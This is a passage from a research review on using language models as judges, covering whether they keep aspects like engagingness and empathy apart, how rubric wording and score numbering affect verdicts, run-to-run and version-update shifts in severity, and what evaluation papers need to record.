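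Newer judges may have less of this problem, but the available tests don't settle it. *MAWILE* (2026) audits GPT-5.6 Luna by editing texts in ways that should or shouldn't change its judgment. On a dataset with ordered scores, Luna detected 63% to 65% of the damaging edits, depending on which model wrote them, and changed its score after about 6% of the harmless ones. Its score also changed 2% to 3% of the time when the text was unchanged. These rates suggest that Luna is fairly consistent but misses many damaging edits. They don't show whether damage to one aspect also lowers its scores for others.

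### Engagingness, interestingness and empathy

Hu and colleagues left out strongly subjective aspects such as interestingness because their method needs edits that clearly damage one aspect without affecting the others. Such edits are hard to find for subjective aspects.

Some definitions make it easier to test whether a judge keeps aspects apart. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), language models score stories on surprise, defined as "how surprising the end of the story was". If a researcher rewrote the ending to be predictable, the surprise score should fall. But the same study defines engagement as how much the reader engaged with the story, and a predictable ending could reasonably reduce that too. If both scores fell, the judge might be confusing the two aspects or scoring both correctly.

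Even spelling mistakes are a doubtful test of empathy. Suppose the warm reply to the grieving user became, "Im so sorry. This breaks my hart, and I'm sending you all the love I can." If empathy means expressed concern, the empathy score shouldn't change. If it means how cared for the user feels, the score could fall because the reply looks careless, or rise because the writer seems to have been crying. Without a definition of empathy, nobody can say which change would be an error.

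GPT-3.5's insensitivity to reordered sentences is therefore little evidence of how it would score empathy. Its strong sensitivity to contradictions is more relevant, because it persisted even when no aspect was named. GPT-3.5 might likewise lower the empathy score of an empathetic reply that gets the user's story wrong, though this would be correct if empathy were defined in terms of understanding.

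The findings on joint scoring are more likely to carry over to empathy and engagingness. Anchoring depends on earlier scores being in the text, whatever they measure, and interference appeared on criteria as different as medical checklists and readability. Feuer and colleagues' style criterion, which covers creativity and a friendly tone, is also fairly subjective. None of these experiments tested empathy or engagingness directly, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. Scoring them in separate calls would still be sensible if the results will appear side by side.

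Consistent scores don't show that a judge model keeps aspects apart. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.87 for judge models' scores on naturalness, coherence and engagingness in Topical-Chat, but a judge that gave its overall impression as the score for all three aspects could be just as reliable.

The best sign that judges can separate subjective aspects comes from Cao and colleagues, who asked a separate question about each attribute when comparing texts. Most judges found a textbook definition of inflation more informative than a balloon analogy, but the analogy more interesting. Most also preferred a pun about stolen lamps to a sympathetic reply, although they found the reply more empathetic. In these hand-picked cases, at least, the judges could not have based all their answers on a single impression of quality.

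## Does a written definition change the scores?

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude from Hu and colleagues' results that judge models often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. But a definition can succeed by changing the scores, by making judge models agree more with one another, or by making them agree more with people.

A written definition can change judge models' scores and make them agree with each other without bringing them closer to people's scores. Suppose two judge models are given only the word "engagingness", and one gives the reply about giving cream to a cat a 4 while the other gives it a 2. With the longer prompt, which defines the word, both give it a 3. If people gave the reply a 4 because they liked its warmth, the judges' scores are still one point away from theirs on average, as they were without the definition.

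### Reversing the criterion

One way to test whether a criterion's meaning affects a judge model's verdicts is to reverse that meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using replies from two chatbots. A language model rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, and a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, applied both versions to the same replies. Its verdict reversed as it should for only 16.8% of one chatbot's replies and 32.2% of the other's. In most of the remaining cases, the judge marked the reply as failing both versions.

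Some of those double failures may be correct, since a reply that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". The judge was also weak in general. When the team kept the criterion and replaced a reply written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Its verdicts are therefore poor evidence of how stronger models read a rubric.

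Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the reply. Its balanced accuracy, which gives passes and fails equal weight, was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would get 0.5. The classifier could score this well even if the judge took the replies into account, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Small chatbots will often fail a criterion that requires a particular drug at a particular dose, so anyone could guess the verdict without reading the reply. Bagaria and colleagues raise this possibility, and they ran the reversal tests because of it.

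### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

The most informative test of written definitions uses much newer judges. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) examined whether disagreement between judge models could show which parts of a rubric need rewriting. Their panel of five models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) scored 400 SummEval summaries, 1,000 HealthBench items and the 360 Topical-Chat replies from USR.

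The procedure has four steps:

1. An editor model, also Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each aspect into clauses. (HealthBench's 34 categories of criteria stay as they are.)
2. The five judges apply every clause to a fifth of the data and briefly explain their verdicts.
3. For each clause, the researchers calculate how many of the ten pairs of judges disagree. If three judges pass a summary and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.
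4. The editor rewrites the most disputed clauses, up to half of those for an aspect and never more than five. It sees the texts that divided the judges and the judges' explanations. Where possible, it also attaches examples that all five judges passed or failed.

These edits did not use human ratings. The judges then scored the rest of the data with the edited rubric and five others. One of the five was a control in which the editor rewrote the same number of clauses, 23 in total, chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. Without the control, any improvement might just mean that rewriting helps whichever clauses are rewritten.

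The table shows how well the five judges agree with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) and how well their combined scores agree with people's. Not all datasets use the same measure of agreement with people, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Rubric | SummEval: judges | SummEval: people | HealthBench: judges | HealthBench: people | USR: judges | USR: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
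| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Published judging prompts | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| Rewritten in one go | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |
| Split into a list of clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| List with disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| List with other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |

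On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control, so the choice of clauses mattered more than the rewriting itself. The editor belongs to the same family as three of the judges, so it may have chosen wording that suits Claude models. But agreement also rose among the three small judges, each from a different company.

Agreement with SummEval's experts did not detectably change. Kendall's tau fell by 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or a small loss is still possible. Han and Kim point out that a procedure without human ratings has no information about which reading of a clause the annotators intended. An editor that resolves an ambiguity may therefore give all five judges the wrong reading.

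Rewriting the disputed clauses led to slightly lower agreement with people than rewriting the other clauses did. The difference ranged from 0.007 to 0.022 across the three datasets, but every confidence interval included zero. This is only a hint that making judges agree with each other can lower their agreement with people.

Before the evaluation, Han and Kim decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. Alpha fell by 0.012 on HealthBench and rose by 0.027 on USR, so neither change counted as an effect. Agreement with people rose by 0.005 on USR and fell by 0.023 on HealthBench, but the fall was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

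HealthBench was a weak test because the editor rewrote only five of its 34 categories, or 15% of the items. On USR, the judges already agreed fairly well on several qualities, including the scale from dull to interesting, which Han and Kim call "Engaging". With the original wording, the judges' alpha on a small sample was 0.671 for this scale, compared with 0.341 for fluency in SummEval. The editor rewrote two of the five clauses in the "Engaging" scale, but Han and Kim report the effect only as an average over USR's six qualities, so their experiment doesn't show whether clearer wording helps judges score interestingness.

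### When there is an official answer

Judges may also agree because they have something to compare a text with, whatever the definition. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six judges (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) scored the same answers to 12 questions with less and less guidance. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

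The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when Lin removed the criteria and the descriptions of the score levels but kept the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. Without the official answer, the judges could still separate good and bad answers to a maths question, presumably because they could work out the answer themselves. On questions that they could only check against the official answer, the spread of scores fell to about a third.

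The detailed criteria added almost nothing once the judges had the answer. Engagingness has no official answer, and a judge can't work one out, so the exam results are weak evidence about whether criteria would matter there. Three of the 12 questions, all essays, also lacked an official answer. The judges gave the six models' essays nearly the same average score at every level of guidance, even with a rubric of up to 26 score levels. Because Lin had no human markers, the experiment can't show whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

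### Which edits bring judges closer to people

An earlier comparison found that judge models often agreed with human ratings about as well when given only the name of an aspect as when given a full rubric. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judge models a generic request to rate quality, the name of a criterion, or a full rubric. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human ratings at an average of 0.468 with only the name and 0.469 with the rubric. On Topical-Chat, the correlation was 0.426 either way, though the rubric helped on datasets of stories.

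Such a result has two possible explanations. GPT-4 Turbo may already have interpreted the names much as the rubric defines them, as people who trust the model's own usage would expect. Or it may have scored by its own standard regardless of the rubric, and that standard happened to match people's ratings equally well. Correlation with human ratings can't distinguish these explanations, because it would be the same under both.

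In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested specific rubric edits on student essays and on chatbots' attempts to follow instructions. The human raters had used the original rubrics, and only the judge models got the edited ones. One edit added background information and three example essays with high, medium and low human scores. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the human scores on one essay task, where the judge scored each criterion in a separate call.

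| Criterion | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples and context | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organization | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

The edit helped GPT-4o on all five criteria, and on all eight criteria in the other two essay tasks. It mostly brought GPT-4o up to the level Llama had reached without the edit, while Llama got slightly worse on four of the five. A team that tests a new rubric on one judge therefore can't assume it will help another.

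GPT-4o's improvement may differ from Han and Kim's result because the examples came from different sources. Huynh and colleagues took theirs from essays that people had already scored, so the examples showed how people applied the criteria. Han and Kim's examples were texts on which the judge models already agreed. The two studies also used different judges and tasks, which could contribute to the difference.

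Breaking a broad criterion into narrower ones didn't reliably help. On instruction following, GPT-4o's tau was 0.536 when it gave one overall score. Tau fell to 0.464 when the model answered a yes-or-no question about each part of the instruction in a separate call, and to 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one call, where it said yes far too often. Huynh and colleagues suspect that tau fell partly because they used the share of yes answers as the score, which gives a trivial requirement the same weight as an essential one.

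They also conclude that complex rubrics tend to reduce agreement with people. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from comparing a few essay tasks that also differ in other ways.

### Numbers that carry their own meaning

A definition of each score level is meant to fix what the numbers mean. In the longer prompt for the cream reply, a 3 means that the reply contains an opinion or personal detail, and the prompt could just as well have called that level B. But a judge model's training data contains many scales on which 5 is good and 3 is mediocre, so the model may give the reply a 4 for being good in general, even if the reply doesn't fit the description of a 4.

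Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers and leaving the descriptions unchanged, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then subtracted the reversed scores from 6 to return them to the original scale. A judge that relies only on the descriptions should give the same score under both versions after this conversion.

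Judge models also change their scores when nothing in the prompt has changed, so the researchers ran the ordinary version twice and measured only the extra disagreement:

effect of reversal = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary and a reversed run

On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score in 90.1% of cases when it repeated the ordinary version, but in only 65.2% when the numbers were reversed, an effect of 0.249. The effect on GPT-5.4 was much smaller, at 0.042. Reversal caused some extra disagreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and in 30 the effect was larger than 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful difference.

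Six of the seven judges were most sensitive to the numbering when they scored coherence or relevance, and least sensitive when they scored consistency with the article. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge can check consistency against the source but has to construct its own standard for coherence. If they are right, the numbering should matter even more for engagingness and empathy, but none of the SummEval aspects tests this. On another benchmark, however, safety was among the most affected qualities, even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

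The experiment shows that the written descriptions don't fully determine the scores. It doesn't show that scores on ordinary scales are wrong, because a scale on which 1 is best is unusual and people would probably slip now and then too. Averaging the ordinary and reversed scores brought judges' scores slightly closer to people's in 13 of 14 comparisons on two benchmarks, usually by 0.01 to 0.02, but required scoring each text twice.

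A judge model can also explain a criterion correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested a HealthBench criterion that a reply meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply asked such questions and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met, adding that "met" meant the reply had failed the requirement. More detail about follow-up questions would not have fixed this, because the error was in how the model interpreted "met".

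### Conventions that the rubric never states

Even a judge that follows the written definition perfectly may disagree with human raters, because the raters may not have followed it. Rao and Callison-Burch found the clearest example in the ratings of interesting replies. USR has a second part based on PersonaChat, the getting-to-know-you task, which uses the same scale from dull to interesting as the Topical-Chat part. The researchers gave three judge models and a classifier identical wording for both parts.

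| | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| How far below people's ratings the judges scored, on a three-level scale | 0.01 to 0.31 levels | 0.73 to 1.03 levels |
| Share of people's ratings at the top level | 34.7% | 59.4% |

The judges and people ranked the replies fairly similarly in both datasets, so they differed mainly in how severely they scored. On PersonaChat, the judges matched people's level at most 26.7% of the time. Raising every score by one level would have increased this to at least 69.5%, but it would have made the Topical-Chat scores worse, so no single reading of the wording fits both sets of ratings.

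Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that people judged each reply by comparison with others in the same dataset. A remark about someone's dog may seem very interesting next to other small talk and dull next to surprising facts about tennis. A simpler possible explanation is that judges took the wording literally. The top level mentions "an interesting fact", and only the Topical-Chat replies are based on supplied facts, so these judges would have had less reason to give PersonaChat replies the top level. The samples were also small, at about 72 and 60 replies.

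Other ratings also seem to depend on unwritten habits. USR includes a rating for whether a reply is understandable, which the wording given to the judges treats as independent of whether the reply is "otherwise well-formed". One reply reads, in effect, "I don't watch it but I don't really watch it." The judges called it understandable, but two of the three people disagreed. In 18 other cases, people marked a reply as using the supplied fact although no fact had been supplied, but the judges mostly disagreed. USR's annotators had discussed a trial round before they began, so they may have shared conventions that aren't in the rubric.

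Results on essays by school-age learners of English suggest that judge models agree more closely with human raters when a definition names specific features of the text. The levels for grammar differ only in vague words such as "many", "some" and "minimal". Trained raters know how many errors are normal for such learners, but the rubric doesn't include this. The three judge models and the classifier matched the raters' grammar level on between 0.4% and 19.0% of essays, whereas the raters matched each other on 50.4%. The levels for cohesion mention things that a reader can point to, such as transitional words, and the judges matched the raters' cohesion level on 35.8% to 44.6% of essays, close to the raters' own 45.3%.

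A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, complicates this explanation. Given the same text and no examples, it matched the raters' grammar level on 40.7% of essays, and its developer has disclosed nothing that explains how. Rao and Callison-Burch also identified the conventions by looking through the judges' errors afterwards, and the judges may simply tend to avoid high scores. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the same wording to untrained people. If those people scored the essays as low as the judges did, the rubric would be missing something the trained raters knew. If their scores matched the trained raters', the problem would lie with the judges.

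## Can the scores be repeated and compared?

Suppose a paper reports that a chatbot scored 3.7 for engagingness, and another team wants to use that score. The team might run the same judge again, use a newer version of it, switch to a different judge, or compare the 3.7 with a score from another paper. Any of these can produce a different number for the same replies, and the difference is harder to interpret if the paper didn't define engagingness.

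| Comparison | What can differ | What an undefined criterion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge and prompt, another run | Chance | The judge may read the word differently in each run |
| Another judge | The model | A different reading can pass for a difference in severity |
| A newer version of the same judge | The model, sometimes under the same name | The reading can change while the prompt stays the same |
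| Another paper with the same aspect name | Texts, wording, scale, judge | Readers can't tell whether both papers measured the same quality |

### Running the same judge again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 a model should always choose the most probable word, so repeated runs should match, but they often don't. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict 13.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The remaining changes probably come from rounding and from the way the provider's computers group requests.

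Newer models differ in how consistently they repeat their scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports three runs at temperature 0 on 15 items from a Thai law exam. Agreement between the runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Repeatability also depends on the aspect. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 gave similar scores for SummEval's coherence and consistency from run to run, but their self-agreement on fluency was very low. This is surprising because fluency seems easier to define than coherence. Perhaps self-agreement was low because the summaries differ little in fluency. If nearly every text gets a 5, a few stray 4s can bring alpha close to 0.

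*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar problem with another reliability statistic. In a simulation, a judge that erred on 4.72% of its verdicts could have a reliability anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A low reliability can therefore be due more to the choice of texts than to the judge.

Rankings of whole systems are steadier than individual verdicts, because random changes mostly cancel out over hundreds of texts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes ten runs of the same judge on each of two chatbot benchmarks. Individual verdicts changed, and some chatbots in the middle of the ranking swapped places, but the same chatbot always came first and none went from beating the baseline to losing to it. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the uncertainty from rerunning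 the judge was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so its developers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

An undefined criterion could make repeated scores vary more, because a judge might reward the cream reply's warmth in one run and penalize its lack of a question in the next. But the scores would still be repeatable if the judge rewarded warmth every time. Zhu points out that repeated runs with one prompt only measure randomness in the model's output. A researcher has to vary the prompt's wording to find out whether the scores depend on it.

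### Replacing the judge

When a score changes after a team switches judges, the new judge may be more accurate, have different biases, or be worse at this kind of text, or the software that extracts the scores may handle its answers differently. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this uncertainty *evaluator-replacement ambiguity*. No judge was best on all four of their datasets, so a team can't resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the generally stronger judge is right.

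If a criterion has no definition, two judges may also disagree about what the word means. Han and Kim raised agreement among five judges on SummEval by rewriting disputed clauses, which suggests that unclear wording causes some of the disagreement.

Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026 measured the difference in severity. It used 2,377 essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, and 1,400 were in English. The Portuguese essays could get up to 200 points for each of five competencies, or 1,000 in total. Twelve judges from four providers scored every essay at least three times, except for one judge that did not score the English essays. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, setting the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. The study took 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460.

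On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored an average of 30 points above people, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below them. That put the two judges 219 points apart, or 44 points on each competency, which is more than a full step on its scale. Yet their correlations with people's scores were 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a judge by correlation would therefore see almost no difference between these two.

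Trained human raters differed much less than the judge models. On the English essays, the two raters' average scores were at most 1% of the score range apart, while those of the most lenient and most severe judges were 15% to 33% apart. The extremes of 11 judges will be further apart than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large.

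Severity matters most when a score has to reach a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays would have passed on human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity affects which judge looks best. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by a kappa statistic, which measures agreement with people and penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Sunkavalli then estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, corrected for it on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the preregistered result was null because the largest reversal was 0.029 and chance alone could produce one of up to 0.107.

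The null result is limited evidence because the test could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, while the judges' agreement with people ranged from just 0.18 to 0.38. The test also covered only the ranking of judges, not the ranking of the essays or of systems that a judge might score.

Scoring each essay several times made the results more consistent, but nine of the twelve judges met Sunkavalli's standard for consistency with a single score per essay, and the other three needed only the average of two. However, averaging doesn't make a severe judge less severe.

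Even a paraphrase of the rubric could change which judges were severe. The order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau was 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56). A correction for a judge's severity under one wording may therefore not work under another.

### Updating the judge

All five version changes in the audit shifted severity on the Portuguese essays by more than chance would explain:

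| Old version | New version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient, and Claude Sonnet shifted in one direction and then the other. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of each shift could come from changes in the platform's software rather than in the model.

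Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that it would stay the same while severity changed, making updates hard to notice. A team that tracks agreement would probably notice a large update, but it still wouldn't know how far severity had moved or in which direction.

One judge in Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4, has no English scores because the provider restricted access to it as an old version between the Portuguese and English rounds. The model then refused all 12 essays that Sunkavalli used to check for changes.

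The main remedy is to have the judge score some essays that people have already scored, then correct for the average difference. This reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) from 191 points to 160 with 100 such essays, and to 167 with only ten. It removed almost all of the apparent 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. For Nova Lite, the share of essays it wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. The correction adjusts for a judge's general severity but not for its disagreements with people about particular essays.

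To detect an update, a team can score the same essays at regular intervals. A set of 20 essays would have caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change in Opus required about 100 essays. Sunkavalli also recommends using dated model versions where a provider offers them, and scoring each competency in a separate call, which reduced the halo effect.

This audit shows that written criteria are not enough to make scores comparable. Because all the essays had written rubrics, it doesn't show how much worse the shifts would be without definitions. Measuring that would require the same judges to score the same texts with and without definitions, before and after an update.

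Correcting for an average difference works well only if the update has mainly changed severity. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge with a formula that separates severity from two other things that can change:

score = g(Σ wₖ × zₖ + b)

Here *z* is the judge's assessment of quality *k*, such as novelty, *w* is the weight it gives that quality, and *b* is a constant that sets how lenient the judge is. *g* converts the total into a score on the scale. If only *b* changes, the texts stay in the same order and a correction can restore the old scores. If the weights change, some texts swap places, and the old scores alone aren't enough to work out which. If *g* becomes flat, the judge gives nearly every text the same score, so a correction can recover little.

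Zhang and Yang tested three updates of open-weight models on proposals for machine-learning research. Each judge selected the top 30% of the proposals:

| Update | Main change | Top 30% that changed | Increase over repeated runs of one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 percentage points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Different order | 39% | 35 percentage points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Nearly constant scores | 59% | 14 percentage points |

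The last column matters because the selection also changes when the same version scores the proposals twice. This variation accounted for much of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral. For Gemma, almost all of the turnover came from the update, although the average score hardly changed. The new version gave weak proposals lower scores and strong ones higher scores, which partly cancelled out in the average.

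The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote different and specific comments about each one, so a researcher who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of texts before relying on it. If it gives nearly all the texts the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If the texts' ranking changes more than it does between repeated runs, the team should score everything again or keep the old version. If only severity has changed, a correction is enough. These judges had written rubrics too, but the formula suggests why a missing definition would make updates riskier. A definition such as "how much the reply gives the other speaker to respond to" at least specifies which qualities should count, while the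 word "engagingness" alone leaves all the weights to the model.

### Two readings that reverse a ranking

In a constructed example, chatbot A asks a lot of questions and chatbot B tells users surprising facts. Two judges agree on how well each chatbot invites a response and how interesting its content is. But their only criterion is the word "engagingness", and they weight the two qualities differently. Judge 1 gives a weight of 0.8 to inviting a response and 0.2 to interesting content, and judge 2 does the reverse.

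| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites a response | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Has interesting content | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| **Engagingness, judge 1** | **4.0** | **2.8** | **3.4** |
| **Engagingness, judge 2** | **2.5** | **3.7** | **3.1** |
| Judge 2, corrected for severity | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Chatbot A wins by 1.2 points with judge 1 and loses by 1.2 points with judge 2. Neither result is an error, and rerunning either judge would give the same winner.

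A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that judge 2 is 0.3 points stricter. Adding 0.3 to its scores makes the averages match but leaves the ranking reversed.

The problem is harder to see when the scores come from separate papers. Suppose one paper uses judge 1 and reports 4.0 for chatbot A, while another uses judge 2 and reports 3.7 for chatbot B. A reader would conclude that A is slightly more engaging, although neither judge gives the two chatbots similar scores. If both papers had published a definition, the reader would at least know that the scores measure different qualities.

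### Four versions of fluency on one benchmark

Researchers have made comparisons like this difficult even when they use the same texts and human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the instructions that SummEval's annotators received for fluency with the prompts in three papers that tested judge models on the benchmark:

| Instructions | What fluency means | Scale | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
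| SummEval's annotators | Whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical | 1–5 | Five summaries at a time |
| Prompt with a new definition | The summary's grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1–3 | One summary at a time |
| Prompt with SummEval's definition | The same as for the annotators, but with the lowest score labelled "disfluency" | 1–5 and 1–100 | One summary at a time |
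| Prompt without a definition | Not stated | 1–10, or a choice between two | One summary at a time, or a pair |

Chehbouni and colleagues object to "disfluency" because the word refers to a problem with speech, so even the prompt that kept SummEval's definition added a confusing word to it.

The scales differ in the number of levels and in what the top score means. The top score on the scale from 1 to 3 allows "few or no errors", while the top score on the scale with SummEval's definition means "perfect fluency". A summary with one spelling mistake could therefore get the top score on the first scale but not on the second, and converting the scores to a common range wouldn't fix this. The different formats can also change the scores.

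If these papers report different correlations with SummEval's ratings, the reason could be the judge, the definition, the scale or the format. A missing definition is harder to account for than a different scale, because readers can't tell which meaning of fluency a model used. The effect may be small for fluency, since most meanings of the word involve well-formed sentences, but the meanings of engagingness have much less in common.

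### Are human evaluations easier to repeat?

Human evaluations have many of the same problems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, call an experiment *repeatable* if others can run it again with the same design, and its results *reproducible* if they come out the same. They estimated that published information was enough to repeat only about 5% of human evaluations in language processing, or about 20% with help from the authors. In a random sample of 26 experiments, they could always identify the aspect being judged, but they could tell in only five whether the evaluators had seen a definition of it.

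The work was part of ReproHum, a project in which laboratories in several countries repeat one another's evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how the original plan failed. They wrote to ask about 116 papers, received replies for 39%, and got enough information for only 20. Students had often left and nobody had kept their files. The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. They gave up on exact repetition and decided to standardize and correct each experiment, run it twice, and compare the two new runs.

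*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the repeats from 2023 to 2025. Its main measure, a coefficient of variation, is how much a system's score varies between the original evaluation and its repeats, as a percentage of the average. Belz and colleagues consider values up to about 10 good and values above about 30 poor. Evaluations that shared a criterion name weren't equally reproducible. Three evaluations of fluency, each repeated twice, had values of 9.9, 22.0 and 26.9.

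Some groups of people differed mainly in how harshly they scored, as judge models do. When new evaluators repeated a rating of the readability of questions and answers for children's stories, they gave all three systems lower scores (3.85 instead of 4.71 for one of them) but ranked them in the same order. In other cases the order changed. In an evaluation of how well six systems preserved the meaning of a sentence, the system that originally came first, with 90 points out of 100, came last in the repeat, with 46.

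Results tended to be more reproducible when experiments used more evaluators, offered fewer possible answers, and asked for comparisons instead of ratings. These are only tendencies, because the experiments differed in several ways at once. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce the results of one comparison of fluency, but they had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants.

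Evaluations by a judge model are easier to repeat than evaluations by people. Another team can repeat one in an afternoon if it has the prompt and the texts and the model is still available, while nobody can reassemble a group of crowd workers from 2019. But groups of people usually change a few members at a time, whereas a model update replaces the only evaluator all at once and also changes other benchmarks that use the same judge.

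### What a paper has to record

The reporting guide *LLJ Cards* (2026) asks researchers to give the judge's model family, version and size, the date of access, any sampling settings, and the final prompt. The evidence on severity, wording and updates suggests a slightly longer list:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with the definition of the aspect, the score levels and any examples | Another judge may supply a different meaning |
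| The scale, and whether the judge saw texts singly, in pairs or in lists | Other teams may compare scores that aren't on the same scale |
| Whether the judge scored aspects together or in separate calls | Scores for other aspects may have influenced the result |
| The exact model version, date and settings | An update can look like a change in the texts |
| The texts, with the conversation or source that the judge saw | Nobody can score them again |
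| The number of runs, all raw outputs, and the rules for extracting and combining scores | Software errors can look like judgments |
| The judge's scores for a fixed set of texts, ideally with human scores too | Nobody can measure how a later judge differs |

Yang, Hou and Yang's work shows why judges' raw outputs should be saved. They had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 0.317. But their software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict. It didn't save the judges' original responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

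*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) comes with an unusually complete record, including paraphrases of the prompts, raw answers, failed extractions, call dates and all the version information the providers returned. But some commercial providers disclose little about the version they are running, so even a careful researcher may be unable to record it.

This gap is most serious when the prompt contains only the aspect's name. If the provider withdraws that version of the judge model, later researchers can't test how it applied the word. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem as long as someone keeps a copy.

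## What does agreement with human raters show?

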